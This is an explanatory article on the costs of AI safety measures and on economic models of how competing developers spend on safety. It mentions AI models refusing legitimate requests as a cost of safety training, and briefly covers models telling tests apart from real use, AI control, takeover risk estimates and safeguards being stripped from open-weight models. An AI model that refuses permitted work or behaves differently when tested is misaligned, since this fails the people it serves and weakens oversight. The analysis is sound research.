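# The costs of AI safety measures and how they differ between developers

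## What safety measures cost and who has to pay

AI safety measures are steps a developer takes to make an AI model less likely to cause harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, testing it before release or guarding it against theft. Nearly all of them have direct or indirect costs. A direct cost is the money, computing power or staff time the developer spends on a measure. An indirect cost is a loss the measure causes, such as a customer leaving after the model refuses a reasonable request, or a release coming three months after a rival's. Nominally the same measure can have very different costs for a company that trains its own models and a two-person startup that downloads one. Developers also differ in cost tolerance, which is how much cost they will accept before they drop or weaken a measure (some theoretical models give each developer a fixed safety budget).

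### The measures and their bills

Safety training changes the behaviour of a model that has already learned to produce text. In the most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they rated highly. In data filtering, the developer removes harmful material, such as certain virology papers, before the model can learn from it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, names three obstacles to filtering at scale: expense, errors and damage to the quality of the dataset. A filter can make errors by letting dangerous text through or by removing useful text.

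Classifiers check what goes into and comes out of a model while people are using it, and block what looks harmful. They are either smaller models or parts of the main one. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidents and misuse, but note that they need extra computing. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that safeguards outside the model spare the developer from retraining it, which takes a lot of computing. A developer that relies on classifiers is therefore partly replacing a large one-time expense with a small ongoing one.

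The remaining measures change the model little or not at all. Testing means trying to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model before its public release. This has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Documentation covers reports on what a model can do and how the developer tested it, along with safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

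| Safety measure | Direct cost | Possible indirect cost | What the direct cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Human raters, researchers, computing | Weaker performance, refusals of legitimate requests | Mostly fixed for each model |
| Data filtering | Building the filter and running it | Lost useful knowledge | Amount of training data |
| Classifiers | Computing for every request | Wrongly blocked requests, slower replies | Use |
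| Testing | Testers, computing, outside evaluators | Later release | Mostly fixed for each release |
| Security | Staff, hardware, access controls | Slower work inside the company | Mostly fixed |
| Documentation | Staff and lawyers' time | Information that helps rivals | Mostly fixed for each release |

Whether a cost is fixed or grows with use matters most for which developers can afford it. For example, if testing costs $1 million, a developer with ten million paying users spends ten cents per user, while one with ten thousand spends $100. A classifier that costs a tenth of a cent per request costs both developers the same for each request. Fixed costs are therefore hardest for small developers to afford. Costs that grow with use are a problem mainly when that use brings in little money, as with a free product.

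### Four kinds of developer

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. A host runs a model, often somebody else's, on its own servers and sells access. A downstream developer builds a product on another company's model or trains that model further for a special purpose. One company can be several of these at once. The Chinese company Z.AI, for example, made its GLM-5.3 model available through an online interface and later published the weights.

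The safety measures available to a developer depend on whether it publishes its model's weights. A lab that keeps the weights private can monitor how people use the model, close the accounts of abusers and repair a fault for everyone at once. A developer gives up these abilities when it publishes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, describes the burden as shifting back to the choice of training data and outward to hosts and downstream companies. An open-weight developer can ship a classifier with its model, but anyone who runs the model can switch the classifier off. It can also publish a repaired version, but downstream developers may not install it. Unless someone further down the chain pays for the missing safeguards, the public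 carries the risk.

Knowledge of these costs is uneven because most of what companies publish about their safety measures comes from large developers. Even for these developers, Bengio and colleagues find too little evidence on whether companies keep their voluntary commitments and what makes that difficult. They also call for more research on how well safeguards work in practice for small and medium-sized firms.

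### The alignment tax

People who work on AI safety call its overall cost the alignment tax, or safety tax. Alignment means getting an AI system to do, or at least try to do, what people want. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines the tax as the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned alternative. Much of this cost is not money, since it includes developer time, extra computing and lost performance. The entry also describes two extremes. With "No Tax", the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", alignment destroys all of the performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between.

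The computer scientist Paul Christiano used the term "alignment tax" in a talk in August 2019, the earliest use Wiktionary records, and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Definitions now differ, so percentages reported in different papers may not be comparable. Wiktionary's definition covers only lost capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds the difficulty of implementing a technique, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) includes financial and procedural burdens. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a comparison across languages, uses "safety tax" for lost reasoning ability and "safety cost" for any loss of usefulness on harmless requests.

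In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, separates performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at something), development taxes (the work of aligning it) and time-to-deployment taxes (the delay before release). Kokotajlo (2020) had already made much the same distinction, between performance, cost and date, in *Three kinds of competitiveness*.

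**Performance.** The usual way to measure lost performance is to compare scores on standard tests before and after safety training. Leike prefers a measure that converts into money. Suppose the unaligned model reaches performance Z on a task, and the aligned one reaches a lower level, Z′. The developer can often close the gap by using more computing at run time, for instance by having the model write several answers and keeping the best. If it takes T% more computing to get back to Z, the tax is T%.

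His simplest example is a model that must always draw two answers where one used to do. Count the computing for one answer as one unit. The aligned model uses two units, one more than before, so the tax is 100%. His next example is a model that needs four answers, but only on 10% of tasks. Leike multiplies four by 10% and gets 40%, which is a slip. The model would have written one of the four answers anyway, so only three are extra, and the tax is 3 × 10% = 30%. Averaging over all tasks gives the same result: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 units, against 1 before. (By the method that yields 40%, always drawing two answers would be a 200% tax.)

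The conversion works only if extra answers can recover the lost performance. If a model refuses a legitimate chemistry question every time, or never learned the chemistry because a filter removed it from the training data, a hundred attempts are no better than one. The measure also leaves out the cost of picking the best answer. The tax can also be negative. Human raters on average preferred the answers of a small version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, although InstructGPT at first scored worse than GPT-3 on some question-answering and translation tests.

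**Development.** This part of the tax covers researchers, software, computing and the pay of the people who rate answers. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT cost about 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. That figure describes one company's pipeline in about 2022 and is no guide to a model of 2026. His other point is more durable. He said that aligning a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken a similar effort, because most of the work did not depend on the model's size. If that work adds 10% to the cost of one model, it adds 100% to the cost of a model that costs a tenth as much and 1% to the cost of one that costs ten times as much. Leike adds that, in practice, the makers of large models probably spend more on alignment because they have more at stake.

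*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes testing whether the work really stays constant by counting how many safety examples models of different sizes need before a given bad behaviour becomes rare. In the paper's toy model, the safety work needed is proportional to the AI model's size raised to an exponent. If the exponent is 0.7, a model ten times larger needs about five times the safety work, so the work grows more slowly than the model. If it is 1.5, the larger model needs about 32 times the work, which the paper calls "alignment debt". Leike's remark amounts to an exponent near zero. A higher exponent would mean a smaller advantage for large developers.

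Safety training delays deployment. When Jan Leike wrote about it, the steps included collecting prompts and sample answers, several rounds of training, and a final check by human raters, and each step needed its own debugging. The process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code. A new developer with nothing to reuse would presumably need closer to nine months. Leike did not expect reuse to keep saving this much time, since sufficiently capable models will need new techniques.

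### When a developer can afford the tax

How much any of this matters depends on what the model is for. Customers who rent a model over the internet can easily switch to another, and Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market. His example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious safeguards, some of which hindered legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users. Leike concedes that the products also differed in other ways, so the case is at best suggestive.

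A safety tax that would ruin a product may be tolerable for AI systems used inside a lab, where no customer is comparing prices. If a developer uses AI systems to do its safety research, and the computing for that research costs 1% of what its next model will cost to build, a 1,000% tax would raise the total to 11%. Leike was describing a prospect, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as present practice, with developers using AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work. Delay still matters, because safety research is of little use if it arrives after the model it was for.

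Paul Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax, which are to pay it or to reduce it through research. EA Forum's *alignment tax* lists two ways to make developers willing to pay. One is to persuade them individually, and the other is to help groups of them coordinate so that they all pay. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) and classed part of AI policy as work that improves the ability to pay. Research can reduce the tax either by improving the kinds of AI that are already easy to align or by making the prevailing kinds easier to align. *Alignment Pretraining* attempts to make the prevailing kinds easier to align. It adds synthetic text to the data a developer already trains on and needs no new algorithm, on the reasoning that developers are more likely to adopt a method that is simple and reduces capability only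 slightly.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests that a system with good assurances of legal compliance might expose its developer and users to less liability, which would turn the alignment tax into an "alignment subsidy". That depends on courts and regulators treating careful developers better.

### Five developers or a hundred

Lower costs make each developer more likely to adopt a safety measure, but when there are many developers, it may still be unlikely that all of them will. Suppose that each developer adopts a certain measure with probability 0.95 and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them adopt it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, for five developers, and 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, for a hundred. To bring the chance for a hundred developers back up to 77%, the measure would have to be cheap enough that each adopts it with a probability of about 99.7%.

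That goal makes sense when one careless developer is enough to cause the harm. *Safety and performance with competing managers* presents a formal model of rival developers in which the chance of avoiding disaster is a product with one factor for each developer, so a single factor near zero makes the whole product small however careful the others are. Dangerous open-weight models come close to this situation. Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it for people without that skill to download.

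The damage from many other harms depends on how many people use models without the safety measure. If a measure prevents bad medical advice, for example, a negligent developer with 1% of the market does about 1% of the harm that would occur if every developer were negligent. If developers have equal market shares and each has a 5% chance of refusing the measure, the expected share of use without it is 5% whether there are five developers or a hundred. The outcome is more predictable with a hundred, because the uncovered share will usually be close to 5%, whereas a single refusal among five developers leaves a fifth of all use uncovered.

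The 0.95 is only an illustration, and developers do not decide independently. They watch each other, answer to the same laws and often build on the same models. If all hundred copied one leading company, the chance of universal adoption would be 95%, the same as for a single developer. If a hundred downstream companies built on five base models and left the models' safeguards untouched, they would behave more like five developers than like a hundred. However, Tse and colleagues note that a flaw in a shared base model then reaches all the products built on it. Competition can also make developers' decisions differ, when one company's caution gives another the chance to win customers by being less careful.

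## Economic models of safety spending among competing developers

Whether a careful developer loses out to a less careful one depends on which limits each faces, who moves first and who bears the losses when something goes wrong. In a formal economic model, researchers make these conditions explicit by assuming what each company wants and can do, then derive what it would choose. This can show that a result follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. The researchers behind the three models below did not fit them to company data. The numbers in the examples are invented, except for one exponent taken from measurements of language models.

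### A strict incumbent and a looser newcomer

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines whether a new company can catch up with one that has far more data. Its model has an incumbent, which is already on the market, and an entrant, which has to match the incumbent's performance to enter the market. Each company has a stock of training examples. It labels some with the answers that perform best and the rest with the answers that are safest, then fits a linear regression to the mixture. Linear regression is much simpler than a language model, but its errors shrink with more data in a similar way. Each company chooses the mixture that performs best within its safety limit. The paper assumes that no company exceeds its limit, because doing so would damage its reputation. Users choose whichever company's model performs better.

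The market-entry threshold is the smallest number of examples with which the entrant performs at least as well as the incumbent while staying within its own safety limit. This number is finite even if the incumbent has unlimited data, because the incumbent has a disadvantage that data cannot remove.

Let α be the share of examples that a company labels for performance, and let L measure how far apart the best-performing and the safest answers are. With unlimited data, the company's safety violation is α²L and its performance loss is (1 − α)²L. Suppose L is 1 and the incumbent's violation may not exceed 0.64. It can then label at most 80% of its examples for performance, since 0.8² = 0.64, so its performance loss is at least 0.2² = 0.04. An entrant with no safety limit labels everything for performance, so its loss keeps falling towards zero as it collects data. Jagadeesan and colleagues use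 an exponent of 0.34, which other researchers had estimated for language models, so the loss after N examples is roughly N^(−0.34). The theorem leaves constant factors open. If they are set to one, the entrant reaches a loss of 0.04 at about 13,000 examples, which indicates only the rough scale.

A looser limit on the incumbent makes entry harder. With a violation limit of 0.81, the incumbent can label 90% of its examples for performance. Its loss then falls to 0.01, and the entrant needs about 760,000 examples to enter.

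When the incumbent's data is limited, the threshold grows with the incumbent's dataset, but more and more slowly. While the dataset is small, both companies' errors come mostly from a shortage of examples, and the entrant needs about as many as the incumbent has. The threshold is then proportional to the size of the incumbent's dataset, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. With more data, the safety labels begin to act like noise in the incumbent's training. The incumbent has to keep its model simpler to avoid learning that noise, so it gains less from each new example, and the exponent falls to about 0.75. Once the incumbent's loss is close to its floor, more data barely helps and the exponent is 0. If the incumbent collects ten times as much data, the threshold therefore rises 10 times in the first range, 5.6 times in the second and not at all in the third. In the example with a floor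 of 0.04, the second range runs from roughly 110 to 65,000 examples. An incumbent with 10,000 examples is within that range, and an entrant could match it with about 3,200.

The result depends on the entrant having the looser limit. Jagadeesan and colleagues also modeled an entrant with its own limit and found that the amount of data it needs rises steeply as the two limits converge. Halving the difference between the two companies' best achievable performance multiplies that amount by about eight, and by fifteen or more when the difference is already small. If the limits were identical, the entrant could not match an incumbent with unlimited data using any finite dataset.

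The economic model assumes a looser limit for new entrants because some laws apply only above a certain amount of training compute, and because the public is more likely to discover the faults of an AI model with many users. Both reasons are plausible for consumer products, but a hospital or bank may well ask more of an unknown supplier than of a famous one. The advantage may also be temporary, since a successful entrant attracts scrutiny too. The economic model does not cover whether the entrant survives, and it accounts only for data, so a newcomer that needs little data might still be unable to afford testing or security.

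In the example, users who switch to the entrant move from a model with a safety violation of 0.64 to one with a violation of 1. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom for safety". A regulator who is strict only with the largest company increases competition partly by moving users to less safe models.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Many developers are each other's customers as well as rivals. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a generalist company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue from the finished product. The generalist brings the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can raise it. If either company withdraws,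 neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each earns half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it adds. Each stops at 0.25, because any more would cost more than it brings in. The product's final safety level is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

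Suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds this level, but the requirement lets the generalist contribute nothing to safety. The specialist then has to supply the whole 0.49 at a cost of 0.2401, and it receives 0.245, which is just enough to keep it from withdrawing. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

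Without the rule, the specialist would still have added only 0.25 when the generalist did nothing. The product would have been worth half as much, and the generalist's share would have shrunk with it. The rule removes this penalty for idleness by guaranteeing that someone else makes up the difference.

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, so the product can lose up to about a quarter of its safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum backfires, and the range of harmful minimums is wider when the generalist's share is larger. In their own worked example, the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The generalist takes about 88% of the revenue, and safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

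The rule can backfire only if it binds the specialist and leaves the generalist free to cut back. A low minimum for the generalist does not prevent this. In the example, a generalist required to reach 0.1 would do exactly that, and the product would still end up at 0.49. A minimum of 0.24, just below what the generalist does without any rule, would remove its incentive to cut back. If the rule binds only the generalist, the specialist still adds its 0.25, so a minimum of 0.35 for the generalist would raise the final level to 0.60.

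Stronger rules on both companies can raise the profits of each. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist 1, each earns 0.5 and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.25 instead of 0.1875, and the product is twice as safe. A private promise to do the same would be unreliable, because once the generalist had delivered 0.5, the specialist would make more money by adding only 0.25. That would leave the generalist with a profit of 0.125, less than the original 0.1875. Laufer and colleagues therefore call regulation a commitment device, and suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for it.

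They then added performance as a second quality the companies can pay for, and solved 49,686 versions of the game with different minimums and revenue splits. The rule again backfired when it was slightly weaker than existing practice and applied mainly to the specialist. When working on safety and performance together is especially expensive, the regulated company handles safety and the other handles performance, so the choice of whom to regulate also determines who bears the direct cost.

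*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of companies to study legal exemptions for open-source models. The regulator chooses how open a model must be to qualify, which affects both whether the generalist releases the model and how much effort the specialist puts into adapting it.

### One provider and several competing firms

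The specialist in that game has no rivals, whereas *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one model provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that all use the same model in their booking chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety training to add, and finally chooses how much to sell. The firms pay for accidents, such as when a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about a cancellation.

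A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (effective safety data)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that training can't prevent. The second term is the cost of imperfect training. It equals b for a model with only its basic safety, and β sets how quickly it shrinks with more data. Suppose a is $2.00 per booking, b is $1.00 and β is 0.5. A booking then costs $3.00 with one effective example, $2.10 with 100 and $2.01 with 10,000, so the first examples save far more than later ones.

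The firm's own examples count in full toward its effective safety data, but the number of provider examples is raised to a power below one because the provider's data suits each firm's business less well. With a power of 0.5, about 10,000 examples from the provider count as 100. If the firm adds 300 of its own, it has 400 effective examples, and a booking costs $2.05.

Suppose that each example costs $1 and that the firm's profit falls by $16,000 for every dollar added to the cost of a booking. The firm then does best with a total of 400 examples, because at that point one more would save about $1 in accidents, which is no more than its price. This total does not depend on how many examples the provider supplies, so the firm buys only the remainder. If the provider's contribution rose from 100 to 200, the firm would cut its own from 300 to 200.

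Each firm spends more on safety than would maximise the firms' joint profit, because part of the $16,000 is business that it would lose to its rivals. Suppose there are ten firms whose services are moderately similar. If all ten had the same extra dollar of cost, prices would rise, no firm would take customers from another, and each would lose only $4,000. To maximise their joint profit, the firms would use this smaller figure and aim for about 159 effective examples instead of 400. Competition therefore makes each firm spend money on safety partly to take customers from the others. It has the opposite effect in the model with the incumbent and the entrant, because safety makes the product worse for users in that model, whereas here it makes the product cheaper to run.

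With more competitors, each firm has fewer sales over which to spread its spending, so adding firms does not necessarily increase safety. The table continues the example for a market of fixed size, where the provider pays 2.5 cents per example and captures half of the gains from each deal.

| Competing firms | Effective examples each firm aims for | Provider's contribution | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
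| 10 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| 20 | 280 | 200 | 280 |
| 40 | 187 | 254 | 254 |

With forty firms, the provider does all the work, because its training serves every customer at once.

The provider may spend too little on safety training because it bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit through fees. With ten firms, it stops at about 10,000 examples, although 40,000 would be best for the industry, given that the firms aim for a final level of 400 in any case. The extra 30,000 would cost the provider $750 and save the firms $1,000 on their own data. The firms would be willing to pay for this together, but each negotiates its fee separately, after the provider has trained the model. The final level is 400 either way, so the provider's underspending wastes money without making the product less safe. When the provider supplies all the safety training, as with forty firms, spending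 less does lower the final level.

The form of the fee also affects how much the provider invests. Under a subscription, the firm pays a fixed fee on top of the cost of the computing it uses. If the provider instead takes its profit as a charge on every token (a small piece of text), it invests less. With ten firms, it invests in about 6,600 examples rather than 10,000.

A strict safety rule can drive an AI provider out of the market. Suppose that a booking costs $2.15 without AI, and that running the model costs 5 cents per booking. At 400 effective examples, a booking with AI costs $2.10, including the cost of running the model. The saving of 5 cents per booking is worth $800 to a firm. After the firm pays $300 for its own 300 examples, $500 remains for it and the provider to divide. If a regulator demands 1,600 effective examples, the saving rises to 7.5 cents per booking, worth $1,200,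 but the firm must now buy 1,500 examples for $1,500. The firm is then better off without the model, and if all of a provider's customers stop using it for this reason, the provider leaves the market. A milder rule can raise safety without driving anyone away. Tsoy notes that a subsidy to the provider, partly funded by taxes on the companies, could also help.

### Why the two models disagree about weak rules

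In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level never lowers safety. For example, the ten firms already choose a level of 400, so a minimum of 390 changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler cost function and to their not modelling downstream competition and bargaining directly. However, Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining over the revenue split. Their model differs from Tsoy's in when that bargaining takes place and how the downstream company responds to the provider's work.

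The specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety the generalist provides, so without a rule, any cut by the generalist lowers the safety of the final product. Under a rule that sets a minimum, the specialist must make up any shortfall, and the generalist takes advantage of this by doing less itself. In Tsoy's model, firms already raise safety to a level of their own choosing, so a minimum below that level gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

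With forty firms this explanation is not sufficient, because the provider supplies 254 effective examples and the firms would be content with 187. If the minimum were 240, the provider could cut back and leave the firms to make up the difference. It does not, because the fee comes later, and any money the firms must spend on safety leaves less to share with the provider. The generalist, by contrast, has already secured its percentage and loses nothing when the specialist's costs rise, as long as the specialist stays.

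Tsoy's order of events seems closer to the ordinary sale of access to a finished model, although most small customers pay a list price without negotiating. The other order fits a partnership in which two companies agree on a revenue share before the work begins. Company data could settle whether downstream developers do less safety work when the underlying model is safer. In both economic models, a rule set slightly below existing practice has no benefit and may do harm, so a regulator needs to know what companies already do.

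### Who pays for accidents

In Tsoy's model, firms invest in safety because accidents cost them money. Moving some of the liability for accidents to the provider changes little, since the provider recovers the cost through higher fees and everyone invests as before. Adding new liability raises safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents it covers. If training cannot, the new liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and safety spending may fall.

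*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies that choose how much effort to put into checking the AI they deploy, and that bear only a fraction of the harm they cause. Their checking effort approaches zero as that fraction does. Each company's effort also produces tools and knowledge that help the others, which gives all of them a reason to wait for someone else to do it. Tsoy's firms have no such reason, because their own safety data helps nobody else. The fraction of harm a firm bears also matters a great deal in Tsoy's formula. If a firm in the ten-firm example paid only a tenth of the accident costs in b, its target would fall from 400 effective examples to about 86. The provider already supplies more than that, so the firm would buy none of its own.

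Tsoy finds that competing firms spend "too much" on safety compared with the level that would maximize either the industry's profit or a measure of welfare that adds the benefit to consumers but leaves out uncompensated harm from accidents. Including that harm can raise the best level of spending. It can also lower it, because safer models are cheaper to use, so companies use them more, and some accidents happen however good the training is.

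Tsoy restricts the model to everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, whose frequency falls smoothly as safety data grows. A catastrophe does not fit that description and could cost far more than the responsible company can pay. The model also has no prize for being first, unlike models of a race to build the most advanced AI, such as the one described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

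## Why developers accept different costs, in models and laboratory games

A safety measure can cost two companies the same amount, but only one of them may adopt it. They may disagree about the danger, or one may have a rival close behind. Theorists have built simple models of both situations, and researchers have turned one model into a game and watched people, and later language models, play it.

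### The safety budget

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris describes a developer that trades the safety of an AI system against its usefulness. Redwood works on AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm. The developer's safety budget, another name for its cost tolerance, is the amount of usefulness it is willing or able to give up. This loss can be expressed as lost speed. For example, a safety measure might reduce usefulness as much as slowing down all of the developer's staff and computing by 20%.

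Suppose a developer will accept a 6% slowdown from safety measures. Monitoring its AI agents slows it by 4% and prevents 20 incidents a year, extra testing slows it by 2% and prevents 6, and a second review of each release slows it by 4% and prevents 8. Within its 6% limit, the developer prevents the most incidents by choosing monitoring and testing, which together prevent 26 a year. It could add the review if researchers halved the slowdowns from monitoring and review, which would keep the total at 6%, or if it accepted a 10% slowdown. In the extreme case, accepting a larger slowdown can mean not releasing a model at all.

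Shlegeris gives two reasons why a developer might have such a budget. A "rushed reasonable developer" shares the values and beliefs of someone who wants more safety, but is under pressure. It may have a competitor one year behind and think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. Such a developer has already weighed the danger of its own AI against the danger of someone else's, so there is little point in urging it to be more careful. Less demanding safety techniques would help it, as would a longer lead, because a developer that is far ahead gains less from going faster. Shlegeris adds that leads are hard to keep, since advances reach rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

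Under "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risk, but people who do care have some influence over the developer. The simplest case is a group of valuable employees who could quit. The company meets their demands up to a certain total cost, and the employees choose what to ask for. If they know what they are doing, they ask for the measures that prevent the most harm for that cost. Because they work there, they can check whether the company does what it agreed to.

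Shlegeris questions his own model for cases where the pressure comes from people with other beliefs, such as regulators, badly informed staff or the public. The company then chooses measures that satisfy them, which may not be the ones that prevent harm. If the public in the example has heard of release reviews but not of monitoring, the company spends its 6% on review and testing and prevents 14 incidents instead of 26. Making monitoring cheaper would not change this, because nobody is asking for it.

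Laws have a similar problem, because legislators have to choose measures in advance and prefer ones that outsiders can verify. A law that limited the risk itself would let companies choose the cheapest way to comply. Shlegeris thinks governments are unlikely to pass such a law. He expects companies to run about a 10 or 20% risk of AI takeover each year, and thinks any government that believed the risk was that high would do something far more drastic than set a limit.

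Cost is therefore only one predictor of whether a company adopts a measure. Adoption also depends on how easily outsiders can understand and check the measure, and on which groups happen to like it. Shlegeris considers such cases plausibly more important than simple bargaining. If he is right, making a technique less costly may do little to increase its adoption until someone influential demands it.

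### What a team gains by skipping safety

The safety-usefulness model takes the budget as given, whereas racing models derive it from competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

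A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance at

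s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2. A shortcut is no more effective against four rivals than against one. However, each of five teams has only a 20% chance of being the winner whose safety level matters, so caution is worth less to it.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the safety level the leader chooses depends on its margin over the runner-up. Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below 0.3. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth 0.3 on average (0.6 × 0.5), so the runner-up doesn't try to overtake. With a margin of only 0.1, the leader would have to reduce its safety level to 0.2 to discourage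 the runner-up. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to bring the top two closer together.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two invented cases. In the first, the teams are bitter rivals (e = 1) and differ little in capability (μ = 1). In the second, the teams are milder rivals (e = 0.5) and differ a lot in capability (μ = 5), so shortcuts matter less.

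| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, bitter rivals: 2 teams | 5 teams | Milder rivals, large differences: 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, and if capabilities differ a lot, a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. The chance of disaster therefore falls from 3% with two teams to 1% with five. Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous whether there are two teams or five, which is a problem for proposals that AI companies should tell each other more about their progress. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy has a drawback too, because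 it makes trust harder to build.

### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds income during the race and a setback that hits only unsafe teams. In each round, safe teams pay a cost, while unsafe teams pay nothing and move 1.5 times as fast. The researchers simulate a population in which teams tend to copy whoever is earning more, rather than assuming that teams are perfectly rational.

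In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than the income from the rounds. Two unsafe teams share the prize 1.5 times as quickly as two safe teams would, so they do better on average if the risk of a setback is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. Above that, both teams would do better if both were safe.

Safe behaviour spreads only when the risk of a setback is much higher. Suppose a team is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much on average. It also reaches the prize 1.5 times as fast, for a total advantage of 4.5 to 1. The risk of a setback has to exceed 1 − 1/4.5, or 78%, to cancel this advantage. Between 33% and 78%, copying each other leads the teams to behave unsafely, which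 leaves all of them worse off.

With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94%, while the lower limit stays at 33%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team takes the prize from all the safe ones.

Income matters more in a long race, and unsafe behaviour then depends mostly on whether anyone detects it. In Han and colleagues' main example, two teams equally split a market worth 4 per round, and safety costs each team 1. If nobody monitors them, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones unless the risk of a setback exceeds 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race. However, they measure social welfare as the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public, so their conclusion applies only to risks that the developers bear themselves.

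### How far apart the rivals are

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates a frontrunner's chance of winning from its lead over a laggard. If both pause, that chance is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is here the mathematical constant, Δ is the lead and σ is the uncertainty of the technology. A player that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the safety level of a racing player, which the paper sets at 0.85.

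If σ is 0.1 (an invented value), B is 1.5. When two players are equal, one that races while the other does not raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.3, racing in the same way raises its chance only from 95% to 99%, while the laggard can go from 5% to 18%. Equal rivals therefore have the most to gain from racing, and a clear leader has the least. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* reaches a similar result with a different model, in which safety tends to be highest when one developer can produce performance much more cheaply than the others, because that developer can afford to spend more on safety.

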